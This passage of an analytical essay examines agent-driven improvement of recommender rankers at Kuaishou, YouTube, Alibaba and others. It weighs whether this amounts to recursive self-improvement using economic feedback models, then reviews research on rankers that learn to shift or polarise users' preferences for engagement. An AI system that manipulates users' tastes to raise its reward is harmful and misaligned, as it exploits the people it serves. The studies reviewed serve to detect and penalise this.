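D is a base score that favours longer watching, β(u) varies with how active the user is, and τ is a threshold below which the post-consumption value does not count. Watch time rose by 0.071%, compared with 0.021% in the first test. The number of videos shown rose by 0.118%, so if both figures are totals for the same users, average watch time per video fell slightly.

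Lao and colleagues call the threshold a quality gate, but as written it removes videos with a low post-consumption value, P. With a threshold of 0.3, a bait video with P = 0.8 still gets a boost, while a good video that few people share gets none. Unless P already accounts for quality, the gate doesn't address the problem the evaluation agent diagnosed. Much of the gain may have come from the new base score, which directly favours watch time, but all three changes went into one test, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

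The first test produced warnings about active devices, young adults and variety. For the second test, Lao and colleagues report only that the guardrails for user experience "remained stable", and give no figures for any of the three. It's therefore unclear whether the second formula removed the side effects or only kept them within the permitted range.

### Guardrails with exceptions

Guardrails at Kuaishou are often warnings rather than fixed limits. Severe damage to a metric blocks a change, while moderate damage sends it to a person for review. Other metrics are only monitored. A change that causes moderate damage can still proceed after an exception review if its gain is "large enough to justify the externality".

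Two other rules loosen the limits. Each part of the business has its own guardrails, so a change to the main feed is checked mainly against the feed's metrics and a few shared stability measures. The system also combines several business goals into one lifetime-value score, so a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another.

Lao and colleagues argue that this design avoids discarding good changes because of noise, and their argument is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a harmless change is checked against 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a rule that blocks a change after any single alarm would reject most harmless changes.

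But the exceptions also weaken the protection where it matters most. Guardrails are meant to stop changes that raise watch time at some cost to users, but the larger the gain, the more likely such a change is to get an exception. The combined score doesn't solve this, because it weighs only business goals and leaves out any harm that doesn't affect them. Lao and colleagues don't publish the thresholds or the weights, and they don't report how many changes have gone through as exceptions.

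The published instructions for the monitoring agent are stricter in one respect. If an experiment runs on both of Kuaishou's apps, a guardrail violation on either one prevents the agent from deciding to keep the change. Perhaps a person can overrule the agent.

### Building rankers from research papers

In a separate study, AgentX read 113 recent papers on recommendation, rebuilt their models and combined parts from different ones. It started 214 experiments and completed 180. In 104 of these, the new model beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production ranker on public datasets. Kuaishou chose 22 of the models to test on users, based on their offline results. Only five improved the live metrics, and two qualified for release, raising the time people spent on live streams by 0.865%.

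*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Ou, 2026) describes a successor in which one agent develops research proposals and another runs the experiments. AUC was above the baseline in 560 of 636 completed experiments (88%). The earlier success rate was 58%, but the baselines differ. The five latest live tests also brought gains, including a 0.3–0.8% rise in watch time from a model that needed about 10% less computing. Ou also tried more complex ways of deciding which experiments to run next, but found no consistent gain in efficiency when the agents already chose their own candidates.

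### Related systems at Alibaba and NetEase

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba's international e-commerce business that revises a ranking model and a library of written advice. (Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a different *EvoRec*, at Kuaishou, whose agents infer what a person needs and plan what to recommend.) Every five rounds, an agent in the Alibaba system reads the latest experiments and derives general rules from them. Under one rule, when accuracy has stalled for three rounds, the system trains the model on popular items that the user did not choose, which are harder than random items to tell apart from the item the user did choose. Applying this rule produced the largest gain of any single round.

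If a new rule resembles an old one, the system merges them, and otherwise it adds the new rule to the library. Mu and colleagues describe no replay test like Kuaishou's, so a bad rule can enter the library without first proving its worth. On the other hand, they did run the experiment that is missing from Kuaishou's account, by freezing the library and letting the agents continue. On Alibaba's data, the frozen version kept between 50% and 63% of the improvement over the original model, depending on the measure. A version without the record of past experiments kept only 17–38%. Revising the advice therefore seems to help, but remembering what happened helps more. (Mu and colleagues appear to have mixed up the labels in their results, since they list a lower recall for the top ten items than for the top five, which is impossible. All four measures point the same way, however.)

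Mu and colleagues then tested the improved model for seven days on an advertising platform in Southeast Asia, with 20% of users in each group. Advertising revenue rose by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%, both statistically significant. They report no measure of whether users were better off.

Researchers have also tried revising other parts of the process, without live users. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate users and criticise the recommendations, while a diagnostic program looks for faults inside the ranker. The system rewrites both the ranker and the diagnostic program. If the simulated users complain of boredom, it can add a measurement of variety to the diagnostic program. It still judges the ranker by a fixed, standard measure of accuracy. *DualEvolve* (Gao, Mou and colleagues, 2026) scores how well an agent conducts its experiments,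 separately from how good the resulting recommender is, and uses that score to revise the agent's instructions. Its tests used public data about films and Amazon reviews.

NetEase, a Chinese games company, uses a system that revises less of itself than Kuaishou's but has run for longer than Kuaishou's three-week trial. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents that rewrite ranking models for a gaming-community app and keep a memory of past experiments. The system does not edit the agents' own instructions. Over several months it completed 1,586 offline evaluations. Engineers choose which candidates to test on users, and a review meeting decides on full release. Nine such reviews record improvements, and those that report a change in viewing time typically show a gain of 1% to 2%. The reviews do not include confidence intervals or the number of candidates that failed.

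Zhang and colleagues also identify a weakness in their design, which they call the KEEP ratchet. When a candidate beats the current model by a set margin in a single run, it becomes the model that later candidates must beat. If it won by luck, a useless or harmful change stays in the code, and every later experiment builds on it. An optional safeguard would have raised the margin to match the normal variation between runs, but it was switched off. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the recorded progress was real, although human checks before release limit the damage mainly to wasted experiments.

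Kuaishou's method for editing instructions has a similar weakness. An edit that wins one replay becomes part of the instructions for the next round, even if it won by luck. The next replay scores those instructions afresh on new tasks, but a bad edit keeps influencing the agent's proposals until a later edit removes it.

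## Is any of this recursive self-improvement?

In *AgentX*, Kuaishou's engineers call their system "not merely automated, but self-improving", and Zuckerberg made a similar claim about Meta. Every system described so far improves something, but this is recursive self-improvement only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

In ordinary learning, the inner loop adjusts a ranker's weights by a fixed procedure. In automated tuning, an outer loop changes that procedure, as when YouTube's agents write a new reward, but the outer loop stays as its engineers built it. In recursive self-improvement, the gains also strengthen whatever produces the next gains, as when a workshop uses its lathes to build better lathes rather than better chairs.

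### From Good to the surveys of 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early account of recursive self-improvement in 1965. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Good and about thirty later writings.

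That "unquestionably" depends on the assumption that the better machine is also enough of a better designer to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the improvements can get smaller until they hardly matter.

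Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it in 2001. He applied it to a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. By 2013 his main question was the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system's thinking improves when the system uses it to improve itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and analyses how the limits of computation restrict the recursive type.

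Recent surveys apply the idea to agents built on language models. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a preprint without peer review, divides an agent system into five parts: the language model, the harness, the data system, the trainer and the improvement mechanism. The improvement mechanism decides what to change in the system and how. If x is the state of the whole system and Imp the improvement mechanism, one step of self-improvement is

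x_next = Imp(x)

Imp is itself part of x, so a system could in principle rewrite it. The survey calls a system recursive only if it can do so, and sets out five levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Nothing: people make every change |
| 2. Assisted | Proposes changes, which people check and apply |
| 3. Programmatic | Proposes, checks and applies changes to its own parts, using a fixed improvement mechanism |
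| 4. Bounded recursive | Also rewrites its improvement mechanism, within a limited domain |
| 5. General recursive | Does the same across broad and changing domains |

Other definitions are looser or stricter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, also from 2026, counts any update that a system brings about in its own model, prompts, memory or tools. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has since separated this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' own productivity rises at a compounding rate. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster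 than exponential. METR's researchers found the usage so confused that they stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

These definitions can disagree about the same system. An agent that rewrites its own search method every night but never gets better would meet a definition based on what the system can edit, but not one based on growth. A fixed program might train better and better versions of the language model inside it. It would stay at level 3 because its improvement mechanism never changed, yet each new model could make the next one much easier to find. How fast a system might improve depends more on the strength of this feedback than on whether the system can edit every part of itself.

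### When gains compound

Suppose that a change makes an improver 10% better, and that the improver then finds a further gain k times as large because of it. The gain after that is k times as large again, and so on. The simple sum is

10% + k × 10% + k² × 10% + … = 10% / (1 − k)

The total gain is 10% with k = 0, 20% with k = 0.5, and 100% with k = 0.9. (Multiplying the gains instead of adding them gives 21% at k = 0.5, so adding is a close approximation while the gains are small.) Once k reaches 1, each gain is at least as large as the one before, and the total has no limit. When k is below 1, the feedback still helps, but the gains shrink toward zero unless something else, such as more engineers or more computers, keeps progress going.

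Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of this feedback for AI research as a whole. Their model has three links. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same computing. A more capable model adds to the company's research effort. More research effort leads to better algorithms. They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing if

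(algorithms per unit of research) × (research per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithms) > 1

The product on the left plays the part of k.

To measure the link from research to algorithms, they compare how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. Each year, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to about a third of what it was the year before, while research staff and computing for experiments have each roughly tripled. The ratio of the growth rates is therefore about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

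They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. The product therefore passes 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

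The evidence on that last link is poor. Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which makes each point worth about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Their estimate of k is about 0.56. At that value, a 10% gain in algorithms would lead to a further gain of nearly 6%, then about 3%, and so on, for a total of about 23%.

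They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure comes from a report on yet another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it can only be roughly matched to the 16 points. Engineering is also only part of research, so a company whose engineers work four times as fast does not make discoveries four times as fast.

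The conclusion that AI research is below the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, which outsiders can't measure well. The calculation assumes a threefold improvement a year, but one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises k to about 1.2, above the threshold. An estimate of 2.5-fold, for the largest models, lowers k to about 0.47.

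Their alternative method estimates the weakest link from spending. It multiplies the share of a research budget spent on running AI models by a factor, estimated at 0.15 to 0.3, for how much improving the models matters compared with running more copies of them. No company publishes that share. If it were 10% (an invented figure), k would be only 0.1 to 0.2. The estimates behind the factor date from 2023 and combine two separate studies, so this method is no more reliable than the survey.

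### What happens after full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a later stage, in which AI does all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to training new systems. They assume that the supply of chips stays fixed. If software then becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.

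Research effort in this case rises at least as fast as efficiency, so two of the three links in Cunningham and colleagues' chain multiply to at least 1. The outcome then depends on the third link, from research to algorithms. Eth and Davidson find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts this link above 1. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and that the first systems to fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the same link is right on the boundary, at 1, so a modest error in either direction would change the prediction.

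Davidson and Houlden extended the analysis in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They start with a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Besides the returns to research, their model includes the size of the initial speed-up, how far software is from its limits, and how much less each additional researcher adds when many work in parallel.

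The main dispute is over whether a shortage of computing for experiments would hold back automated research. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a fixed supply of chips would leave a growing number of automated researchers waiting for results. Suppose that computing for experiments counts for two-thirds of research effort and thinking for one-third. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise effort by only 26%, since 2 to the power 1/3 is 1.26. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make this objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they shared the piece, allowing for the bottleneck divides the returns by about three, to below 1. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs,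 so the same chips can run more of them.

That answer works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped mostly in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms would be of limited use to a company until it had more chips. But researchers may have found that sort of improvement because their companies were building larger models every year, which gave them little reason to look for any other sort. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for improvements that help in smaller runs.

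Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of feedback from the speed of progress. His version of the condition is

R = (χ × a) / σ > 1

Here a is how much a better AI system could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after reviews, tests and other delays, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The formula doesn't include the money and effort spent on research, so a company can progress quickly with R below 1 by spending a lot, or pass 1 without anyone noticing at first. R can also fall again as the easy discoveries run out.

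### The missing link at YouTube and Meta

YouTube's agents run on Gemini, and they improve a model that ranks videos. A better Gemini would probably help them. When Wang and colleagues compared versions of the system, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Flash model did more damage than any other change except removing the history of past results. But a better video ranker doesn't make Gemini write better code. Likewise, using Claude to improve Meta's search ranker doesn't improve Claude.

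Under the survey's definition, the ranker isn't one of the parts that such a system would have to change, because it is what the agents produce. The agents' journal does change, and it helps them, but the returns to experience can shrink. An agent with no history had a normalised loss of 1.05 (lower is better), compared with −0.72 with only the best five past results and −0.84 with the full history. The intervals around the last two overlap almost completely, so most of the benefit may come from a few good examples.

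One change at YouTube, the eightfold speed-up in training, did strengthen the process that produced it. This is real feedback, but other parts of the process limit its effect. In a hypothetical example, a candidate trains for eight hours and then spends two weeks in a live test, so each cycle takes 344 hours. Cutting training to one hour shortens the cycle to 337 hours, a saving of 2%. Even instant training would save hardly any more. The agents can prepare a better list of candidates while they wait, but they can't make users reveal their preferences any faster.

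Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a growth spurt. If AI improves only one part of a process, the other part increasingly limits the overall improvement, and the gains shrink. In a recommender, the limiting part is the slow measurement of live users.

A better ranker can also contribute to language models less directly, by raising advertising revenue, since Google and Meta both spend revenue on developing them. Cunningham and colleagues include this type of feedback in their model and note that it can operate within a single company. The effect of one ranking change is very weak. If a change raised a company's revenue by 1%, far more than the gains reported at YouTube would suggest, and its computing for training rose by 1% as a result, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that its next language model would score about 0.065 points higher. That is roughly a fifteenth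 of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Years of better rankings have surely helped to pay for today's language models, but so has every other profitable part of these companies.

### Kuaishou's flywheel

AgentX comes closer, because its harness-evolution layer edits the instructions of the agents that improve the recommender. Its level depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the recommender together with its agents, AgentX resembles level 4, because the agents are the system's improvement mechanism and software rewrites part of it, although people still approve ideas and releases. If the system is the agents alone, AgentX is level 3 at most, because the harness-evolution layer is what improves them, and Kuaishou describes that layer as a fixed procedure.

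The second reading is more useful for judging whether gains compound. Better instructions produce new working sessions, and the layer learns from those sessions, so each round affects the next. But the evaluator that diagnoses faults and the agent that writes the edits don't improve. The agent that receives the better instructions may also leave them fewer faults to correct.

*AgentX* claims much more. It describes a "self-iterative flywheel" and promises that human effort will turn into "compoundable leverage". In its three-week trial, the number of running experiments grew fourfold and the number of changes fit for release grew 2.5-fold. Taken at face value, these figures give an elasticity of ln 2.5 / ln 4, or about 0.66, which means that 10% more experiments would bring about 6.5% more successes. The counts are too small for a firm estimate, but such diminishing returns are usual when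 people or programs search the same space more intensively, and Meta's search agent had them too.

A flywheel could overcome diminishing returns if each success made later experiments much cheaper or better. Records of failed ideas prevent wasted experiments, but they don't supply good ideas. Kuaishou's brainstorm agent already has replay scores of 98%, which leaves little room for further gains. New tasks or stricter criteria could create more room, but the layer would first need a way to detect when its criteria had become too easy.

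The more ambitious part of Kuaishou's claim is that it also uses the records of every experiment to train its foundation models, the general language models that the agents run on. If that training made the models better researchers, the system would be improving its own ability to do research, which YouTube's system does not do. But the published method edits only instructions, and the paper outlines a future in which a second group of engineers is responsible for the agent framework and the foundation models. Those engineers may well improve the system quickly, though the improvement would then come from them, as it does in most software companies.

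### AlphaEvolve and the developers' own measures

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose agents edit source code, contrasts more clearly with the ranking systems. It sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Faster training lets Google produce a more capable Gemini with the same amount of computing, and AlphaEvolve can then use that model. AlphaEvolve can benefit from its own work in this way even if its procedure stays the same, so the survey's levels would not capture the most important thing about it.

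The hardware limits how much can return. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code already uses half of what the hardware can do, it can become at most twice as fast. The gain also doesn't return until Google trains and releases another Gemini. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits the pace because the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. With R = 1.2 and a cycle of half a year, the effect could grow by at most 44% in a year, no matter how much research the company did between releases.

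Developers of language models have begun to publish figures on how far AI speeds up their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with about four times at Anthropic.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
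- When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

All four show AI doing more of the work, but none measures k. Lines of code are a poor guide to discoveries, since an agent may write ten lines where a person would write three. OpenAI's figure measures an input, and a share can grow 100-fold from a very small start. People also misjudge their own productivity. A 2025 METR experiment timed experienced programmers at work and found that AI tools slowed them down. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is a good reason not to rely on surveys. To measure k directly, one could give similar research teams successive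 versions of a model and compare their progress.

These developers are nevertheless measuring the right loop, the one in which a model helps to improve its successor. At Anthropic, Claude helps write the code that trains the next Claude, so improvements from its work can carry over to the model that takes over that work. YouTube's experiments don't change Gemini, and running a hundred times as many wouldn't either.

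### Early steps or ordinary automation

There is a serious case for treating the ranking systems as early steps toward recursive self-improvement. Agents already do much of the work of improving rankers, which is machine-learning research similar to the work of improving language models. Google and Meta own both kinds of model, so either company could adapt its agents, and its methods for reviewing proposals and catching invented results, from one kind of work to the other. In Burtsev's model, several groups whose feedback is too weak to sustain itself can pass the threshold together if each group's discoveries make the others more productive. The feedback could also become stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised the productivity of research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

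The opposing argument is that these systems automate a job and leave it otherwise much the same. LinkedIn's program was choosing and testing settings in 2018, and it would be odd to call that recursive self-improvement. Language models widened the range of possible changes from numbers to code, which greatly expands what a search can find, but the changes it finds don't improve the system doing the searching. The agents' results are also ordinary in size. In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report that the agents' launches did better, on average, than 64% of the launches that engineers made by hand over six months, judged by the metric for YouTube as a whole. That is a good record for a program whose language model cost about $20,000 to run over the same length of time, but it is also what one would expect from a competent engineer.

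Skill at ranking might not carry over to language models anyway. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with well-defined tasks such as optimising code, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. They think the narrow kind is more likely to accelerate in the near term. An agent that learns which rewards suit YouTube's watch page gains an even narrower skill than optimising code.

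The evidence favours describing the systems at YouTube and in Meta's search as ordinary automation, and Kuaishou's as having a weak form of feedback. The argument that these systems are early steps toward recursive self-improvement is mostly about what companies could do next with the same tools. It would be much stronger if a company trained its agents' language model on records of ranking experiments and showed that the new model found better changes than the old one. The closest published attempt is the training cycle Meta describes for KernelEvolve, but Meta has not yet published results from it.

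## Can an outer loop learn to change users instead of serving them?

An outer loop can raise a safety problem without being recursive. A ranker that predicts clicks can become more accurate either because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict. The latter happens if users' tastes narrow, or if people with unusual tastes stop opening the app. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. The paper tests in small simulations whether adding an outer loop makes a system exploit such changes.

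A shift of this kind can be harmless or even intended. A working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which changes the data the alarm receives. The worry with rankers is that the score could rise because people have changed, rather than because the recommendations have improved as the company wanted.

### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Suppose that showing someone football clips this month makes them more of a football fan next month, and that football fans are easy to predict. Ordinary training takes each record in the log as given and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that click. It ignores the effect of today's clip on next month's clicks, so it doesn't push the ranker to show football in order to make users easier to predict. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to change the user is present, because doing so would raise accuracy, but hidden, because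 the ranker learns as if the incentive weren't there. The ranker may still change people's tastes by accident, so hiding the incentive doesn't guarantee safety.

An outer loop compares whole rankers after they have run for a while. If one ranker happens to make its users more predictable, its later score includes the benefit, and the loop keeps it. This can happen without any person or program identifying why that ranker scored higher, and without any change to the metric.

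The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training, a method published in 2017 that trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it measures each learner's performance and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to the hyperparameters and resumes training. This gives it more control than Bayesian optimisation usually has, because it copies model weights many times during a single training run.

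### Two small tests

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its error is the squared distance between prediction and result, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest average error in any single round. However, whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the average error by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. The learner can therefore reduce its total error by predicting the second number badly.

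The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the reward in the next by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own later situation.

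Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests, but those with population-based training often failed, particularly when the population was large and the interval short. A large population is more likely to contain a rare learner that improves its future situation, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

An outer loop's longer view can't fully explain the failures, because population-based training also caused them when it acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training was also exploiting a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators tend to be in the higher-reward row of the table. In support of this, they found that Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, could fail without an outer loop. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from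 a starting point that favoured cooperation. Removing the outer loop would therefore not make every ranker safe.

### A simulated news site

The third experiment resembles a recommender more closely. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, with the more loyal types more likely to appear. A small neural network chooses the type of article for the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Two quantities then change for that type of user:

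new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × (interest in the top article)

new interest in the top article = old interest + 0.003

The simulation then rescales the interests so that a rise in one lowers the others. The loyalty rule reflects people's tendency to return to sites that suit them. The interest rule is based on research in which people found a news story more believable if they had seen it before.

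In each trial, twenty rankers worked on separate copies of the site. In 20 trials, an outer loop compared the rankers' accuracy every ten steps and overwrote the worst with copies of the best. The loop changed no hyperparameters, so copying was its only influence. In another 20 trials with matching random seeds, the rankers trained without the loop.

With the outer loop, the rankers learned faster and became more accurate. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

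An accurate ranker might change users faster simply because it shows them more of what they already like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two conditions at equal accuracy. At low accuracy, users changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training. They changed more with it only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong rankers can exploit the incentive. The cause remains somewhat uncertain, because a ranker's accuracy depends partly on how far its users have changed. The pattern also appeared only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

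The users in this simulation change because the researchers wrote rules that make them change. The experiment suggests that if recommendations do change real people, an outer loop that selects for accuracy can make the change faster and larger.

### Moving rankers between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer credits the learner that made the change.

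Context swapping requires more learners than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. The copies must also not influence each other. In the two small tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

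Moving rankers between copies of the simulated news site had no clear effect on how fast or how far users changed, and it slowed learning for the rankers that had no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies drift apart, so the best recommendations for one audience are wrong for the next.

A real platform would have the same difficulty, since no two groups of users stay alike under different rankers. Its users also share posts across test groups, which breaks the condition that the copies be separate. If a company moved people between candidate rankers every few days, it could no longer measure slow effects, such as the decline in activity that took two years to appear in Facebook's clickbait experiment. Detecting such harm requires a long test, in which a ranker can also benefit from having changed its users.

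### Rankers that plan ahead

The simulated news ranker learned only from immediate clicks. Reinforcement learning trains a ranker to increase total present and future rewards, which can give the inner loop itself an incentive to change users. YouTube's learned ranking function already counts rewards from later in a session, though users' tastes have little time to change within a session.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure this effect before a company releases a ranker. The method estimates how much a person would have valued the items they chose under the new ranker if their tastes had been different. It considers two alternatives: the person's initial tastes, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. If someone ends up loving videos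 they wouldn't have valued highly with either set of tastes, the ranker has probably changed that person's tastes.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. The table gives each ranker's total engagement over ten recommendations, valued in each of the three ways.

| Ranker | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
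| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ranker that planned for long-term engagement scored highest when judged by users' current tastes, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their earlier tastes. The short-sighted ranker pushed users in the same direction, but less. Adding the two comparisons to the training objective largely prevented the change but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but few companies would accept it willingly.

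A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so it would have to estimate them from logs. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this on 7,500 simulated histories. The model ordered the rankers correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. "Natural" tastes are also a rough standard. People sometimes welcome a new interest that random recommendations would never have given them, and the penalty would count that against the ranker.

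*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines a more direct kind of manipulation called user tampering, in which a ranker changes a person's opinions through its recommendations because the change brings more reward later. Under the paper's stricter test, a ranker exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect preferences.

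In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning ranker recommends 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to 75%. They based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

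The ranker learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the recommendations identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the other side, and the last half showing posts the user now agreed with more strongly. A rough calculation shows how this could increase clicks. The strong-left user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing posts. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the other 22 posts would get 16.5, for a total of about 17. Centrist users didn't react to opposing posts in this way, and the ranker showed them what they liked.

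A much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the time and then keeping to the source that had done best. Some of its random choices will have polarised users too, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that manipulation earned hardly more reward than a simple strategy, even though Kasirzadeh and Evans found that training repeatedly led to manipulation.

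Krueger, Carroll, Kasirzadeh and their co-authors all used simulated users whose responses they had chosen in advance. Their results are evidence of what learning systems do when people respond in those ways, but finding out how people actually respond requires experiments on real platforms.

### Evidence from real users

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One feed contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the other the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

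Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards people's political opponents (by 0.24). After reading its political tweets, people felt worse about the other side. They rated the engagement feed as a whole very slightly higher than the chronological one (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). In Twitter's own A/B tests, engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site. An outer loop that selected for time would therefore have kept a ranker whose political tweets people said they didn't want. But Milli and colleagues surveyed people about a feed at a single moment, so their results show what the ranker selected and how readers reacted, not whether anyone changed permanently.

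*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring lasting change. It randomly assigned US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one. Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.21). Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

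Switching the algorithm off did not produce an opposite change. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who had started following activists through the algorithm kept following them after switching it off. Differences between the groups may also help explain the asymmetry, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which wasn't the default.

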